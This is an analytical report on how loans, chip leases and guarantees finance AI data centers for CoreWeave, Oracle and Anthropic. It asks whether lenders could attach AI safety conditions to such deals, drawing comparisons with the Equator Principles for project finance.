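In a typical US syndicated loan, lenders holding more than half of the debt decide whether to waive a breach or demand early repayment. If two banks each held $11 billion of a $22 billion loan, they could decide between themselves. If they sold parts of the loan until 22 lenders held $1 billion each, at least 12 would have to agree. Some of those lenders might have bought their share at a discount and want only full repayment.

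ING's auction included a $25 million piece of debt for the New Mexico site, about 0.14% of the $18 billion loan. Its buyer would have almost no influence over the borrower and little reason to study OpenAI's safety practices.

The failed sale of the Texas and Wisconsin debt had the opposite effect, since it left more of the votes with the original banks. Those banks had the votes to enforce the contract strictly, but they also had more to lose from stopping construction, and a public dispute with Oracle would have lowered the price of the loan they were trying to sell.

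### The refinancing wave of 2027 to 2029

Selling a loan disperses the lenders' bargaining power over the borrower, but refinancing could restore some of it. On October 27, 2026, Moody's said that a large volume of loans would fall due from 2027 to 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026).

That warning covered private lending across many industries. It mainly concerned loans made between 2020 and 2022, when interest rates were much lower, according to Caixin's *穆迪：私募信贷对接AI融资，哪些风险点值得关注* (2026). These borrowers will compete with data center developers for some of the same lenders.

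Fairly little data center debt falls due at the start of the period. The research firm BloombergNEF counted about $13.4 billion of fixed-rate dollar debt maturing in 2027, according to Eastmoney's *万亿债务撞上高息再融资！AI基建即将面临“利率冲击波”？* (2026). Refinancing all of it at October 2026 yields would raise developers' interest rates by 2.85 percentage points, adding about $380 million a year in interest. The count probably leaves out most bank construction loans because they usually carry floating rates. If the Texas and Wisconsin loans run for four years, as construction loans often do, they will fall due around 2029.

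Demand for credit will grow. On November 30 Moody's forecast that the five largest US cloud companies and CoreWeave would together spend more than $1 trillion on capital projects in 2027 and rely more on debt, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026).

The leverage lenders gain will depend on the state of each site. A finished building with a paying tenant can attract many lenders. Moody's warned that delays in construction, power or the tenant's preparations can postpone revenue and make refinancing harder. It also warned that a completed building may still lack electricity or paying users. The owner of such a building would accept stricter terms, but its lenders would probably first use their leverage to secure repayment.

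The tenant's lease also makes it harder to add a safety condition at refinancing. Blue Owl's data center leases generally run for 15 to 20 years, and those of Ares, another investment firm, run for 12 to 15 years without termination rights. If a landlord on similar terms had to refinance in 2029, its tenant would still have a decade or more left on the lease. The tenant would not need to sign anything new, so the landlord could not easily promise a new lender anything about the models. The lender would have a better chance of getting a safety condition if the original lease already required the tenant to meet an agreed safety standard and report on it to whoever held the debt.

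## CoreWeave's chip-backed loans: what lenders already require

Most data center loan agreements are confidential, but CoreWeave's major ones are public because the company, a neocloud, is listed on the stock market and files them with the US securities regulator. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), signed on May 15, covers a $3.1 billion loan and runs to more than 120 pages. CoreWeave redacted the customers' names and some other details, but most of its promises to the lenders are visible.

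### How the loan works

CoreWeave set up a subsidiary to borrow the money, in a deal led by Morgan Stanley and MUFG. The subsidiary buys servers containing AI chips and provides computing power to two customers under separate contracts. It has pledged nearly everything it owns to the lenders, including the chips, the customer contracts and its bank accounts. CoreWeave also guarantees the debt, so the lenders can seek repayment from the parent company.

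This is a delayed-draw loan, so the subsidiary takes the money in stages as equipment arrives. Each draw can cover up to 71.42% of the cost of buying and installing the equipment, plus fees, and CoreWeave provides the rest. The subsidiary could draw until September 30, 2026, and must then repay the loan in monthly installments until November 2031. The interest rate is 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans.

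### Chips as collateral

Chips are awkward collateral because they lose value quickly. In 2024 CoreWeave borrowed $7.5 billion against its chips and customer contracts at an average interest rate of about 11%. Repayments began in January 2026, just as the chips' market value was falling sharply, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*. The May 2026 agreement assumes that chips lose value evenly over six years, so it would value $100 million of servers at $50 million after three years.

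A lender that seizes chips also needs a building with power and cooling to run them in. CoreWeave therefore has to seek agreements from its landlords that would give the lenders access to the equipment. In some cases it must also seek letters that would let the lenders take over its lease.

The customer contracts matter at least as much as the chips. In March 2026 CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion loan secured on computing equipment and one customer contract. Moody's rated it A3, well within investment grade, and Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on the loan, called it the first investment-grade loan of its kind. The May loan was also secured on chips and contracts but received ratings below investment grade. The difference probably reflects the customers' credit more than the hardware.

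### Conditions for each draw

Before each draw, the subsidiary normally has to show that it owns the equipment and that the equipment is at or near the data center. The halls must have power, and the site must have enough power secured for the whole customer contract. The subsidiary also needs the required insurance and cash reserves, and no serious default may be outstanding on the customer contracts. For some later draws, the subsidiary must deliver written acknowledgment, which can be an email, that the customer has accepted the chips.

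These conditions cover only the customer's role in taking delivery and paying. The acknowledgment is still a useful precedent because it makes a payment depend on a document that only the customer can supply. Lenders could similarly ask a customer to confirm that it had completed an agreed safety test.

Lenders would have little time to refuse a draw, because the subsidiary could draw money for only four and a half months of a loan that lasts five and a half years. If refusing a draw were the only penalty for breaking a safety duty, lenders could not have enforced the duty after September.

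A single bank also has little power to refuse. Lenders with more than half of the debt can waive a condition, and CoreWeave can then replace a bank that refused to agree by having another lender buy its share at face value. A bank that withholds money without naming an unmet condition becomes a "defaulting lender", which limits its voting rights and also lets CoreWeave replace it.

### Who may use the chips

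The subsidiary can sell computing services only under its two customer contracts, apart from an exception whose details CoreWeave redacted. If a customer wants to transfer its contract to another company, the subsidiary may need the consent of lenders holding a majority of the debt.

This right of approval is weak. It applies only if the transfer could have a "material adverse effect", meaning serious harm to the subsidiary's business, its ability to pay or the lenders' legal rights. Harm to the public doesn't count unless it leads to one of these. The lenders can't refuse unreasonably, and the subsidiary decides in good faith whether a refusal is unreasonable. If they don't object in writing within a short period, usually five business days, they count as having consented. One customer contract lets the subsidiary propose a replacement customer, and the lenders can't block a replacement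 whose credit is at least as good.

The clause affects who uses the chips, but its only criterion is whether they can pay. A safety requirement could be added alongside the credit test, so that a replacement customer would also have to meet an agreed safety standard. Without such wording, a lender that rejected a creditworthy customer because of its safety record would probably be acting unreasonably under the contract.

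### Laws, sanctions and security

A covenant requires the subsidiary to obey the laws that apply to it, including future ones, unless a breach would have no material adverse effect. The covenant covers the subsidiary's own conduct, not its customers'. If a new law required cloud companies to check what customers did with their chips, the covenant would automatically cover that duty, but lenders could act on a breach only if it threatened the subsidiary's finances or the lenders' rights.

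The sanctions terms are stricter. The subsidiary may not use the loan to do business with anyone under sanctions where the law forbids it, even if the breach would cost it nothing. This restricts who can be a customer, but not what permitted customers do with the chips. Banks insist on such terms partly because they can break sanctions law themselves by lending, and the agreement specifically bars uses of the money that would put a lender in violation. If a law made lenders liable for unsafe AI, they would probably demand similar terms.

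The environmental covenant is the only one of these that covers other companies' conduct. The subsidiary must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to get tenants and other occupants of its properties to obey environmental laws. A developer that uses the chips over a network probably isn't an occupant. But the clause shows that a borrower can promise to try to influence people it doesn't control, and CoreWeave could make a similar promise about its customers' safety practices.

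None of the subsidiary's covenants sets a cybersecurity standard. Under the closest one, which concerns personal data, the subsidiary must comply with privacy laws, keep written policies and carry out any investigation or repairs that the authorities require. This would not normally cover the theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced in training that a thief would need to run a copy. The customer contracts may set security standards, but the loan agreement does not specify them.

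Security is still the safety requirement that would suit CoreWeave best, because the company runs the machines and could promise to protect them from intruders without asking its customers to change how they develop AI.

### Insurance and reporting

The subsidiary must insure its equipment and prove before each draw that its policies are in force. The lenders' agent, a bank that acts for all of them, has first claim on payouts for damaged equipment. These requirements don't limit what customers do. Lenders could also require liability insurance for harm caused by customers' models, and the insurer might then want to inspect how customers test them. But a model's developer could buy that insurance more easily than the subsidiary could, because the developer has the information the insurer would need.

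CoreWeave has to report in much more detail. The lenders receive monthly reports on installation, quarterly reports on operations and audited annual accounts. The subsidiary must certify that it is complying with its customer contracts and tell the lenders about any material change to them. It also provides the serial numbers of the racks that hold the chips. No covenant specifically requires it to report which models customers train or run on the chips.

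The lenders' agent can make reasonable requests for other information about the project, which probably covers questions about a security breach. But CoreWeave could share only what it knew, and a customer has little reason to volunteer its safety test results. A reporting duty would therefore be easy to add to the loan, but it would reveal little unless the customer contract also required the customer to provide the information.

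### Control of the cash

Customers' payments go into an account pledged to the lenders. The subsidiary uses the money in a fixed order, starting with running costs, fees, interest and principal. It then tops up a reserve that covers three months of interest and one month of principal. CoreWeave can take out what remains if no default is outstanding and the reserve is full.

A "cash trap" can stop CoreWeave from receiving this surplus. If a serious breach of a customer contract gives either side the right to end it, the surplus goes into a separate account until the problem is resolved. Suppose customers pay $150 million in a month, running costs take $30 million and the lenders are owed $80 million. CoreWeave would normally receive the other $40 million, but during a cash trap it would go into the account. After three months the account would hold $120 million, while the lenders would have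 been paid on time and the chips would still be running.

A cash trap may be the best existing mechanism for enforcing a safety duty. Unlike evicting a tenant or stopping construction, it costs the lenders nothing, and CoreWeave recovers the money once someone fixes the problem.

Lenders might not need to change the loan agreement. It already cites a termination clause in the customer contract, and if a serious safety failure gave CoreWeave the right to end the contract under that clause, the failure would trigger the cash trap automatically. But the penalty would fall on CoreWeave, so it would affect the developer only if CoreWeave pressured the developer in turn.

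### What counts as a default

The agreement allows different amounts of time to fix different problems before they become events of default.

| Problem | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Interest is late | Three business days |
| The subsidiary fails to maintain policies against corruption, money laundering and sanctions breaches | None |
| The subsidiary breaks its promises on data protection or general legal compliance | 30 days |
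| The customer contracts are suspended, or a court blocks them | 90 days to replace them with comparable contracts |
| The customer contracts are terminated in full | None |

The lenders therefore already treat one kind of conduct, a failure to maintain the required policies, more strictly than a late interest payment.

The rules on customer contracts could make a safety problem harder to handle. Suppose CoreWeave discovered that a customer had lost control of a model and wanted to cut off that customer's access to the chips. If doing so counted as suspending the contract, the subsidiary would first need the consent of a majority of lenders, because losing one of only two customers would very likely have a material adverse effect. It would then have 90 days to replace the contract or be in default. A court order that stopped the customer from using the chips could have the same result.

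The loan therefore discourages CoreWeave from using its most direct way to restrain a customer. A safety condition would need an exception for such emergencies, ideally one that kept the customer paying.

### Five years of debt on three-year contracts

On August 10, 2026, CoreWeave (2026) announced another delayed-draw loan, for $2.6 billion, arranged by JPMorgan and MUFG. The customer contracts behind its earlier loans of this type lasted until the debt was due. The new loan runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it average only about three. Its customers under these contracts include AI, financial services and technology companies.

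The interest rate is 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, one point more than on the May loan. On $2.6 billion, the extra point costs $26 million a year. CoreWeave did not say in its announcement whether investors bought the loan at a discount to its face value, which would raise the cost further. The two loans have the same ratings, Ba2 from Moody's and BB+ from Fitch, so the shorter contracts probably explain much of the difference in rates. Market conditions may also explain some of it, since investors also demanded more for Meta's El Paso bonds that summer.

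The gap exposes lenders to renewal risk, the chance that customers leave before the debt is repaid and CoreWeave has to find new ones at lower prices. If the subsidiary drew the full $2.6 billion and repaid it evenly over five years, it would still owe $1.04 billion when a three-year contract ended. To repay that over the remaining two years, it would need new customers to bring in at least $520 million a year after running costs, plus enough to cover interest.

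If it couldn't find them, the lenders would have to rely on the chips for repayment. The equipment would be worth $1.82 billion by then on the May agreement's six-year schedule, more than enough to cover the debt. But if newer chips had cut its resale value to a quarter of the original price, it would sell for $910 million, leaving the lenders $130 million short unless CoreWeave made up the difference.

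The gap also gives lenders a chance to influence who uses the chips. Many of the customer contracts will end before the original lenders are fully repaid, whereas Oracle's leases will probably outlast the construction loans for its sites. When a contract ends, CoreWeave can renew it or rent the chips to someone else, subject to criteria in the loan agreement. If those criteria included a safety standard, it would apply to each new contract.

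But lenders would be reluctant to turn away a paying customer when chips were about to stand idle and more than $1 billion was still owed. The standard would have to be in the loan agreement from the start, and lenders would need a reason not to waive it.

### How much leverage the lenders have

CoreWeave depends on outside money far more than Meta does. By the time it closed the August loan, it had raised more than $30 billion of debt and equity in 2026, including three chip-backed loans totaling $14.2 billion in less than five months. A lender that wanted a safety condition could ask for one in the next loan instead of waiting years for a refinancing.

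But CoreWeave has had plenty of lenders to choose from. It reported strong demand for both the May and August loans. CoreWeave (2026) said pricing on the May loan moved by half a percentage point while the banks were selling it, presumably in CoreWeave's favor. A bank that insisted on an unusual condition could have lost the business to a rival.

CoreWeave can also escape a covenant by repaying the loan early. In the first year of the May loan, this would be very expensive because CoreWeave would owe the lenders most of the interest they would have earned until 2031. The charge falls to 2% of the amount repaid in the second year ($62 million if it repaid the full $3.1 billion), 1% in the third, and nothing after that. After the first year, CoreWeave could therefore replace the lenders fairly cheaply if it found a covenant burdensome, provided others would lend on similar terms.

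The harder problem is that CoreWeave's customers control the models. CoreWeave says it borrowed $2.6 billion in July 2025, at 4 percentage points above SOFR, to buy equipment for OpenAI. A safety duty on such a loan would have to appear in both the loan agreement and the customer contract, one contract fewer than at Oracle's sites. But CoreWeave needed OpenAI's contract to get the loan, so it was in a weak position to demand anything from OpenAI.

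CoreWeave would find it easier to impose standard safety terms on the customers behind the August loan, since each probably matters less to its finances. But many of them are likely to be ordinary businesses that use AI rather than frontier developers, so the terms would do less to make the most capable models safer.

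## Anthropic's leased chips: lending against a frontier developer's payments

The customers behind CoreWeave's August loan probably include many ordinary businesses. A much larger deal two months earlier relied on a single customer, Anthropic, which develops the Claude frontier models. The borrower, an SPV called AI XPV Platform, buys Google's AI chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the debt from the rent.

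Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of these chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), according to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by the research group Epoch AI. The investment firm Apollo led the lenders, which included Blackstone and several global banks. Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the investors, calls the deal the largest private financing ever.

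### Three tranches and Broadcom's guarantee

The debt has three tranches. If the SPV runs short of money, it repays A1 and A2 before it repays B.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Reported buyers | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point over US government debt | Banks | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Institutions, including Apollo's insurer Athene | Yes |
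| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Not named | No |

Apollo's structured finance arm, Atlas SP Partners, put in $800 million of equity and in effect owns the SPV, according to 董's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *标杆“芯片融资”交易*. That equity is about 2% of the money raised, whereas CoreWeave had to cover more than 28% of the cost of its equipment under its May loan. Because XPV has so little equity to absorb losses, its lenders depend heavily on a promise from Broadcom, which designs the TPUs with Google and earns more as more of them enter service.

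If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. If the sale raises too little to repay A1 and A2, Broadcom pays the difference, up to a reported $29 billion. Meta gave a similar guarantee for its Louisiana campus, and Morgan Stanley arranged both deals. But Meta guaranteed the value of a site it would use itself, whereas Broadcom is covering the risk that a customer fails to pay.

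If Anthropic defaulted while the SPV owed the full $34.5 billion, and the chips then sold for $20 billion, the A1 and A2 investors would receive that $20 billion plus $10 billion from Broadcom. The B investors would get nothing. Leaving aside unpaid interest and selling costs, these senior investors would lose money only if Broadcom also failed or the chips sold for less than $1 billion. The quality of the senior debt therefore depends more on Broadcom's credit than on Anthropic's, according to 李 in *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*, which draws on the Financial Times.

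### Why the gap in rates overstates the backstop's value

Investors accepted 5.75% on A2 but wanted 8.5% on B, a difference of 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. A2 has Broadcom's promise behind it and is also repaid before B, so the difference doesn't measure the value of the promise alone.

If the chips sold for $32 billion after a default, the sale would repay A1 and A2 in full without any payment from Broadcom, and the B investors would get back $2 billion of their $4.5 billion. A2 would therefore be safer than B even without a backstop, and its buyers would have accepted less than 8.5%. If they had accepted 7%, the backstop would be worth 1.25 points, or $300 million a year. The true figure is unknown because nobody sold a senior tranche without the backstop, and Epoch AI treats the whole gap as an upper bound on the backstop's value.

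Even the upper bound is a little uncertain. 董 reports that the B notes sold at face value, but 李 reports a price of 98 to 99 cents on the dollar. Over five years, that discount would add roughly a quarter to half a percentage point a year to the buyers' return, which would make the gap 3 to 3.25 points.

The gap also doesn't measure what Anthropic would have paid to finance all the chips without Broadcom. Investors who lent $4.5 billion at 8.5% might have wanted a much higher rate to lend more than seven times as much, or refused. Still, the B tranche shows that some investors will rely on Anthropic's rent and the chips' resale value for repayment.

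### Five data centers leased through Fluidstack

Other lenders are financing the buildings. Project companies at five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers and will lease them to the neocloud Fluidstack, which will supply the capacity to Anthropic.

| Site | Project sponsor | Capacity for computing equipment | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
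| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.733 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

The debt per megawatt is close to Cleary Gottlieb's estimate of $8 million to $14 million per megawatt for a building without chips. Lenders have therefore probably supplied most of the money, and they did so before construction began.

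Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the developer. Google's support begins only when the lease does, so until then the lenders rely on TeraWulf's promise to finish the buildings. The Lake Mariner debt carries a rate of 7.75%, two percentage points more than A2. Epoch AI suggests the higher rate compensates investors for possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

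Google may do the same at a larger site in Hubbard, Texas. In July 2026 the parties were negotiating a $15 billion package in which Google would guarantee lease and power payments and probably receive 20% of the project, according to *Anthropic Can't Self-Fund Infrastructure Despite a $965 Billion Valuation* (Park, 2026).

At the Fluidstack sites, a safety condition would have to appear in the loan, the project company's lease to Fluidstack, and Fluidstack's contract with Anthropic. For XPV's chips, it would have to appear only in the loan and the lease.

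### Theseus and Anthropic's own credit line

Anthropic has also begun to arrange sites without going through a neocloud. On August 10, 2026, Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a venture that will develop data centers and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, and funds managed by Macquarie Asset Management will own the venture and provide most of the equity for each project.

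In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to cover any increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by the sites. The promise concerns the effects of the buildings rather than the models, and Anthropic had made similar commitments earlier in the year. But it shows that a frontier developer will accept a cost for the public's benefit as part of a financing plan. Theseus is also new enough that its owners could put a safety term in the first leases, before any lender has committed money.

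In the deals so far, Anthropic is a tenant or a tenant's customer. It borrows in its own name through a revolving credit facility, which lets it borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit. In August, Anthropic expected the facility to exceed its target of roughly $10 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic credit line could exceed $10 billion ahead of IPO*. By September, Anthropic was about to expand the facility to $15 billion, according to AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

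This is the simplest place for a safety condition because Anthropic both signs the loan agreement and develops the models, so the condition doesn't have to be repeated in a lease. Companies also usually have to confirm before each draw on such a facility that they are keeping the promises in the loan agreement. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares to the public in October. The facility is about 11% of that, so Anthropic could turn it down if the banks asked for too much. The banks also had reason to be agreeable, since lending to a company before a large share sale can help a bank win fees from the sale.

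### Whether financing limits the growth of computing

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure, although its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026, Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind those plans, made up of the XPV loan and the debt for the five Fluidstack sites. Lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged, so they were counting on future growth.

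Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. A developer does not need the full cost upfront if it can promise years of rent and a supplier will cover part of the risk. It can also borrow more as its revenue grows, and Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of more than $47 billion by May 2026. Each successful deal should make the next one easier, because lenders can reuse the contracts and check the payment record.

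The argument relies on one company's success, and a study of closed financings leaves out those that failed. It also assumes that suppliers can keep offering backstops. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want the XPV program to support more than 20 gigawatts for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI through 2028, according to Quartz. If every gigawatt needed as much support as the first deal, Broadcom would have to promise up to $580 billion. The real figure would be lower, since the first deal covers somewhat more than a gigawatt and Broadcom's exposure falls as Anthropic pays rent, but lenders would still find it hard to rely on such a large promise. Broadcom has said that demand for computing is outpacing what traditional capital markets can fund, according to Private Equity Wire, although it was promoting an alternative at the time.

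Lenders became more cautious within three months of the study, even about deals with backstops. This affects future deals more than existing ones. XPV's lenders have already committed their money, and about $24 billion of it should reach the SPV by summer 2027. Anthropic's cash could have paid for the XPV chips nearly four times over. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore still looks right for Anthropic through mid-2027. The evidence for it is much weaker for a developer with less cash, or for the next 19 gigawatts.

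Anthropic's computing commitments are also growing quickly. They reached $895.4 billion in its November filing, compared with third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing or keeps finding investors, so a long credit shortage would eventually give lenders more influence over it.

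### How far a condition on the chips would reach

A safety condition in the XPV lease would bind a company that decides how to train its models. It would probably affect the training itself, because Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on developing models. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development. Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers.

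But the XPV chips are only part of what Anthropic uses. It also rents capacity from Amazon and Google, and it pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data center clusters, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If the condition covered only XPV's chips, Anthropic could move a risky training run to another supplier and use the leased chips for customers. Moving would take some engineering work, but probably less than complying with the condition. To be effective, the lease would have to cover Anthropic's conduct wherever it trains its models.

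The other suppliers also give Anthropic alternatives if a lender refuses. Most of its capacity already comes from contracts rather than its own construction. As of June 30, it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, but it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Its chip leases run for about five years, compared with 20 for some of its power contracts. Those who finance new chips will therefore negotiate with Anthropic far more often than those who finance a building.

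### When a supplier replaces the lender's confidence

A lender who doubts a borrower's safety practices would normally worry that a serious accident could stop repayment. Broadcom's backstop removes most of that worry for the A1 and A2 investors, who hold 87% of the XPV debt, because Broadcom would have to cover their losses up to its cap even if an accident forced Anthropic to close. These investors therefore have little financial reason to study how Anthropic tests its models. If one of them refused to lend over safety concerns, another investor could take its place by relying on Broadcom's credit.

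The B investors have a stronger reason to care, since an accident could cost them everything they lent. But they supplied only 13% of the debt, and holders of senior debt usually control the important decisions while that debt is outstanding.

Broadcom has the most to lose and may also have the most influence. It could owe up to $29 billion, and because the deal depended on its support, it could have refused to give the guarantee unless Anthropic accepted a safety condition. But Broadcom also profits from selling more chips, and it receives that profit years before any loss. If it saw a 1% chance that a safety failure would cost it $20 billion, its expected loss would be $200 million. That would be enough reason to ask for regular safety reports, but hardly enough to lose the sale over.

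Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. Under an agreement that took effect on March 31, 2026, Broadcom can accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent on leased chips, so Anthropic receives no cash from the loan, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Anthropic told investors that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026).

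The agreement contains a useful precedent for enforcing a safety condition. Notes issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest instead of 9%. At 13%, the same $1 billion would grow to about $1.90 billion. If a safety failure counted as a breach, Broadcom could charge the higher rate at little cost to itself. Unlike CoreWeave's cash trap, this penalty would fall on the developer.

### Sixteen draws

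XPV's investors pay out the money as the chips arrive, in about 16 draws averaging about $2.2 billion each over a little more than a year. This schedule keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment the lenders could sell after a default. It might also seem to give them a chance to ask about safety at each draw.

The sponsors designed the deal to prevent that kind of uncertainty. Latham (2026), which advised Apollo, describes the money as "committed, certain capital". Failing a safety test could have been one of the grounds for refusing a draw if the investors had insisted on it before they signed in mid-2026. As in CoreWeave's May loan, the draws will end years before the final repayment.

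The next XPV deals offer a better opportunity to add a safety condition. The first deal provides a model for later contracts, so a condition in the next one could become standard for every developer in the program. That would suit Anthropic better than a condition aimed at it alone. Mowshowitz reads its filing as saying that it will accept evaluators inside the company, but will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. Lenders could therefore probably get Anthropic to promise access for evaluators. Anthropic would find a promise to pause training more acceptable if OpenAI made it as well, but the program can't bind a developer that gets its chips and money elsewhere.

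### What Anthropic tells investors about safety and debt

On October 26, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warns in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic added text on AI safety in its November amendment to the filing.

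Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust with no financial stake in the company can generally choose most of the directors, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Lenders have no role in these arrangements, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. A lender that wanted to rely on Anthropic's public purpose would therefore have to write a version of it into a contract.

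Anthropic has publicly filed a credit agreement, a chip lease and its financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, although it redacted many commercial details. The reported terms mostly concern money and delivery. Rijo notes that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. According to Cape Fear Advisors, an Amazon credit facility becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. None of the reported terms ties funding to how Anthropic tests or secures its models.

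Google's revenue targets could even discourage Anthropic from delaying a model for safety reasons. If a delay made the company miss a target, it might lose funding just as its income fell. It would still owe rent, as it did when the US government forced it to withdraw two models in June 2026. Repaying XPV's $34.5 billion evenly over five years would take $6.9 billion a year before interest, so a long delay could be expensive even for a company with Anthropic's cash.

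None of the ten main lessons Mowshowitz draws from the filing concerns lenders' influence over safety, but he does conclude that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Lenders could address that concern by promising not to treat a delay for safety reasons as a default and letting Anthropic postpone some payments while it fixed the problem. Anthropic would have more reason to accept this than a new restriction, but the lenders would have to wait for their money, and Broadcom would probably have to agree to extend its guarantee.

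## The Equator Principles and the Dakota Access Pipeline

No public account of the AI financings described so far mentions a promise about how anyone develops or tests a model. But many banks attach environmental and social conditions to loans for projects such as pipelines, dams, mines and power plants, under the Equator Principles. In 2016, 17 banks, several of them committed to the Principles, agreed to finance the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States. They then faced months of public pressure to withdraw.

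### How rival banks came to share a standard

Before 2003, no industry-wide law dealt with the environmental and social risks of bank lending (Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier, *Self-regulation in sustainable finance*, 2019). Campaign groups publicly attacked banks for the projects they financed. The Rainforest Action Network, a US environmental group, was especially persistent, and Citi drafted the Equator Principles partly in response to such criticism (Amiram, Gavious and colleagues, *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*).

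The banks borrowed most of the principles' content from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies. Wright (2011), in *Global Banks, the Environment and Human Rights*, notes how unusual it was for such fierce competitors to cooperate. One attraction of a common standard was that a developer could not escape it by moving to another bank that had signed.

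According to *Banking on Sustainability*, ten banks launched the Principles in Washington on June 4, 2003, including Citigroup, Barclays, ABN AMRO and Royal Bank of Scotland. Contreras and colleagues count eight adopters that day, in a list that omits ABN AMRO and includes Credit Suisse, Crédit Agricole, Rabobank, UniCredit and Westpac. Membership grew to 92 institutions by early 2018 and 138 by January 2023.

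The standard spread partly through shared loans. Contreras and colleagues mapped 18,729 project-funding collaborations between institutions from 2003 to 2014. Institutions under the most peer pressure from existing members were 33% more likely to join than those under the least. Public campaigns also raised the chance of joining, but the largest institutions were mostly unaffected by them. If an AI safety condition spread in the same way, its adoption would depend heavily on which banks adopted it first.

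### Which loans the standard covers

The current version of the rules, the fourth, took effect in 2020. The Equator Principles (2020) apply to project finance, and to advice on it, when the project costs at least $10 million. They also apply to loans to ordinary companies when most of the loan goes to one project that the borrower controls, the loan runs for at least two years, and both the whole loan and the individual bank's commitment are at least $50 million. The other products they cover are bridge loans, which fund a project until longer-term money arrives, and certain loans for refinancing or buying a project.

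*The Equator Principles Implementation Note* (Equator Principles Association, 2020) gives the example of a company that borrows $500 million and spends $300 million of it on a new wind farm. The Principles cover the loan because more than half goes to one project. They would not cover the loan if the company spread the money across its existing operations.

Applied to the AI financings in the earlier sections, these rules give uneven results.

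| Financing | Type of debt | Do the Principles apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Louisiana campus | Bonds | No, bonds are not among the products covered |
| Texas and Wisconsin data centers for Oracle | Construction loans | Yes, for any member bank in the group |
| CoreWeave's servers | Loans secured on equipment | Probably not, because the rules exclude asset finance |
| Anthropic's leased chips | Debt repaid from an equipment lease | Probably not, for the same reason |
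| Anthropic's credit line | General corporate borrowing | No, unless most of the money goes to one project |

The Principles therefore apply more reliably to the building than to the chips inside it. They cover a refinancing only if lenders applied them to the original loan, the project has not changed materially and it is still incomplete. The new lenders must then take reasonable steps to carry over the client's existing promises, but a bank that refinances a finished data center has no such duty.

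### From first review to signed loan

An Equator bank (one that has adopted the Principles) first sorts each project by the harm it could do. Category A projects could cause significant harm that is "diverse, irreversible or unprecedented". Category B projects could cause more limited harm, usually confined to the site and largely reversible. Category C projects pose little or no risk, and few of the later steps apply to them.

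For a Category A project, the client must prepare an environmental and social impact assessment. The assessment covers pollution, human rights and climate risks, and proposes ways to prevent harm or compensate for it. If the project and its electricity supply will emit more than 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, the client must also study lower-emission alternatives. Category B projects often need only a narrower assessment.

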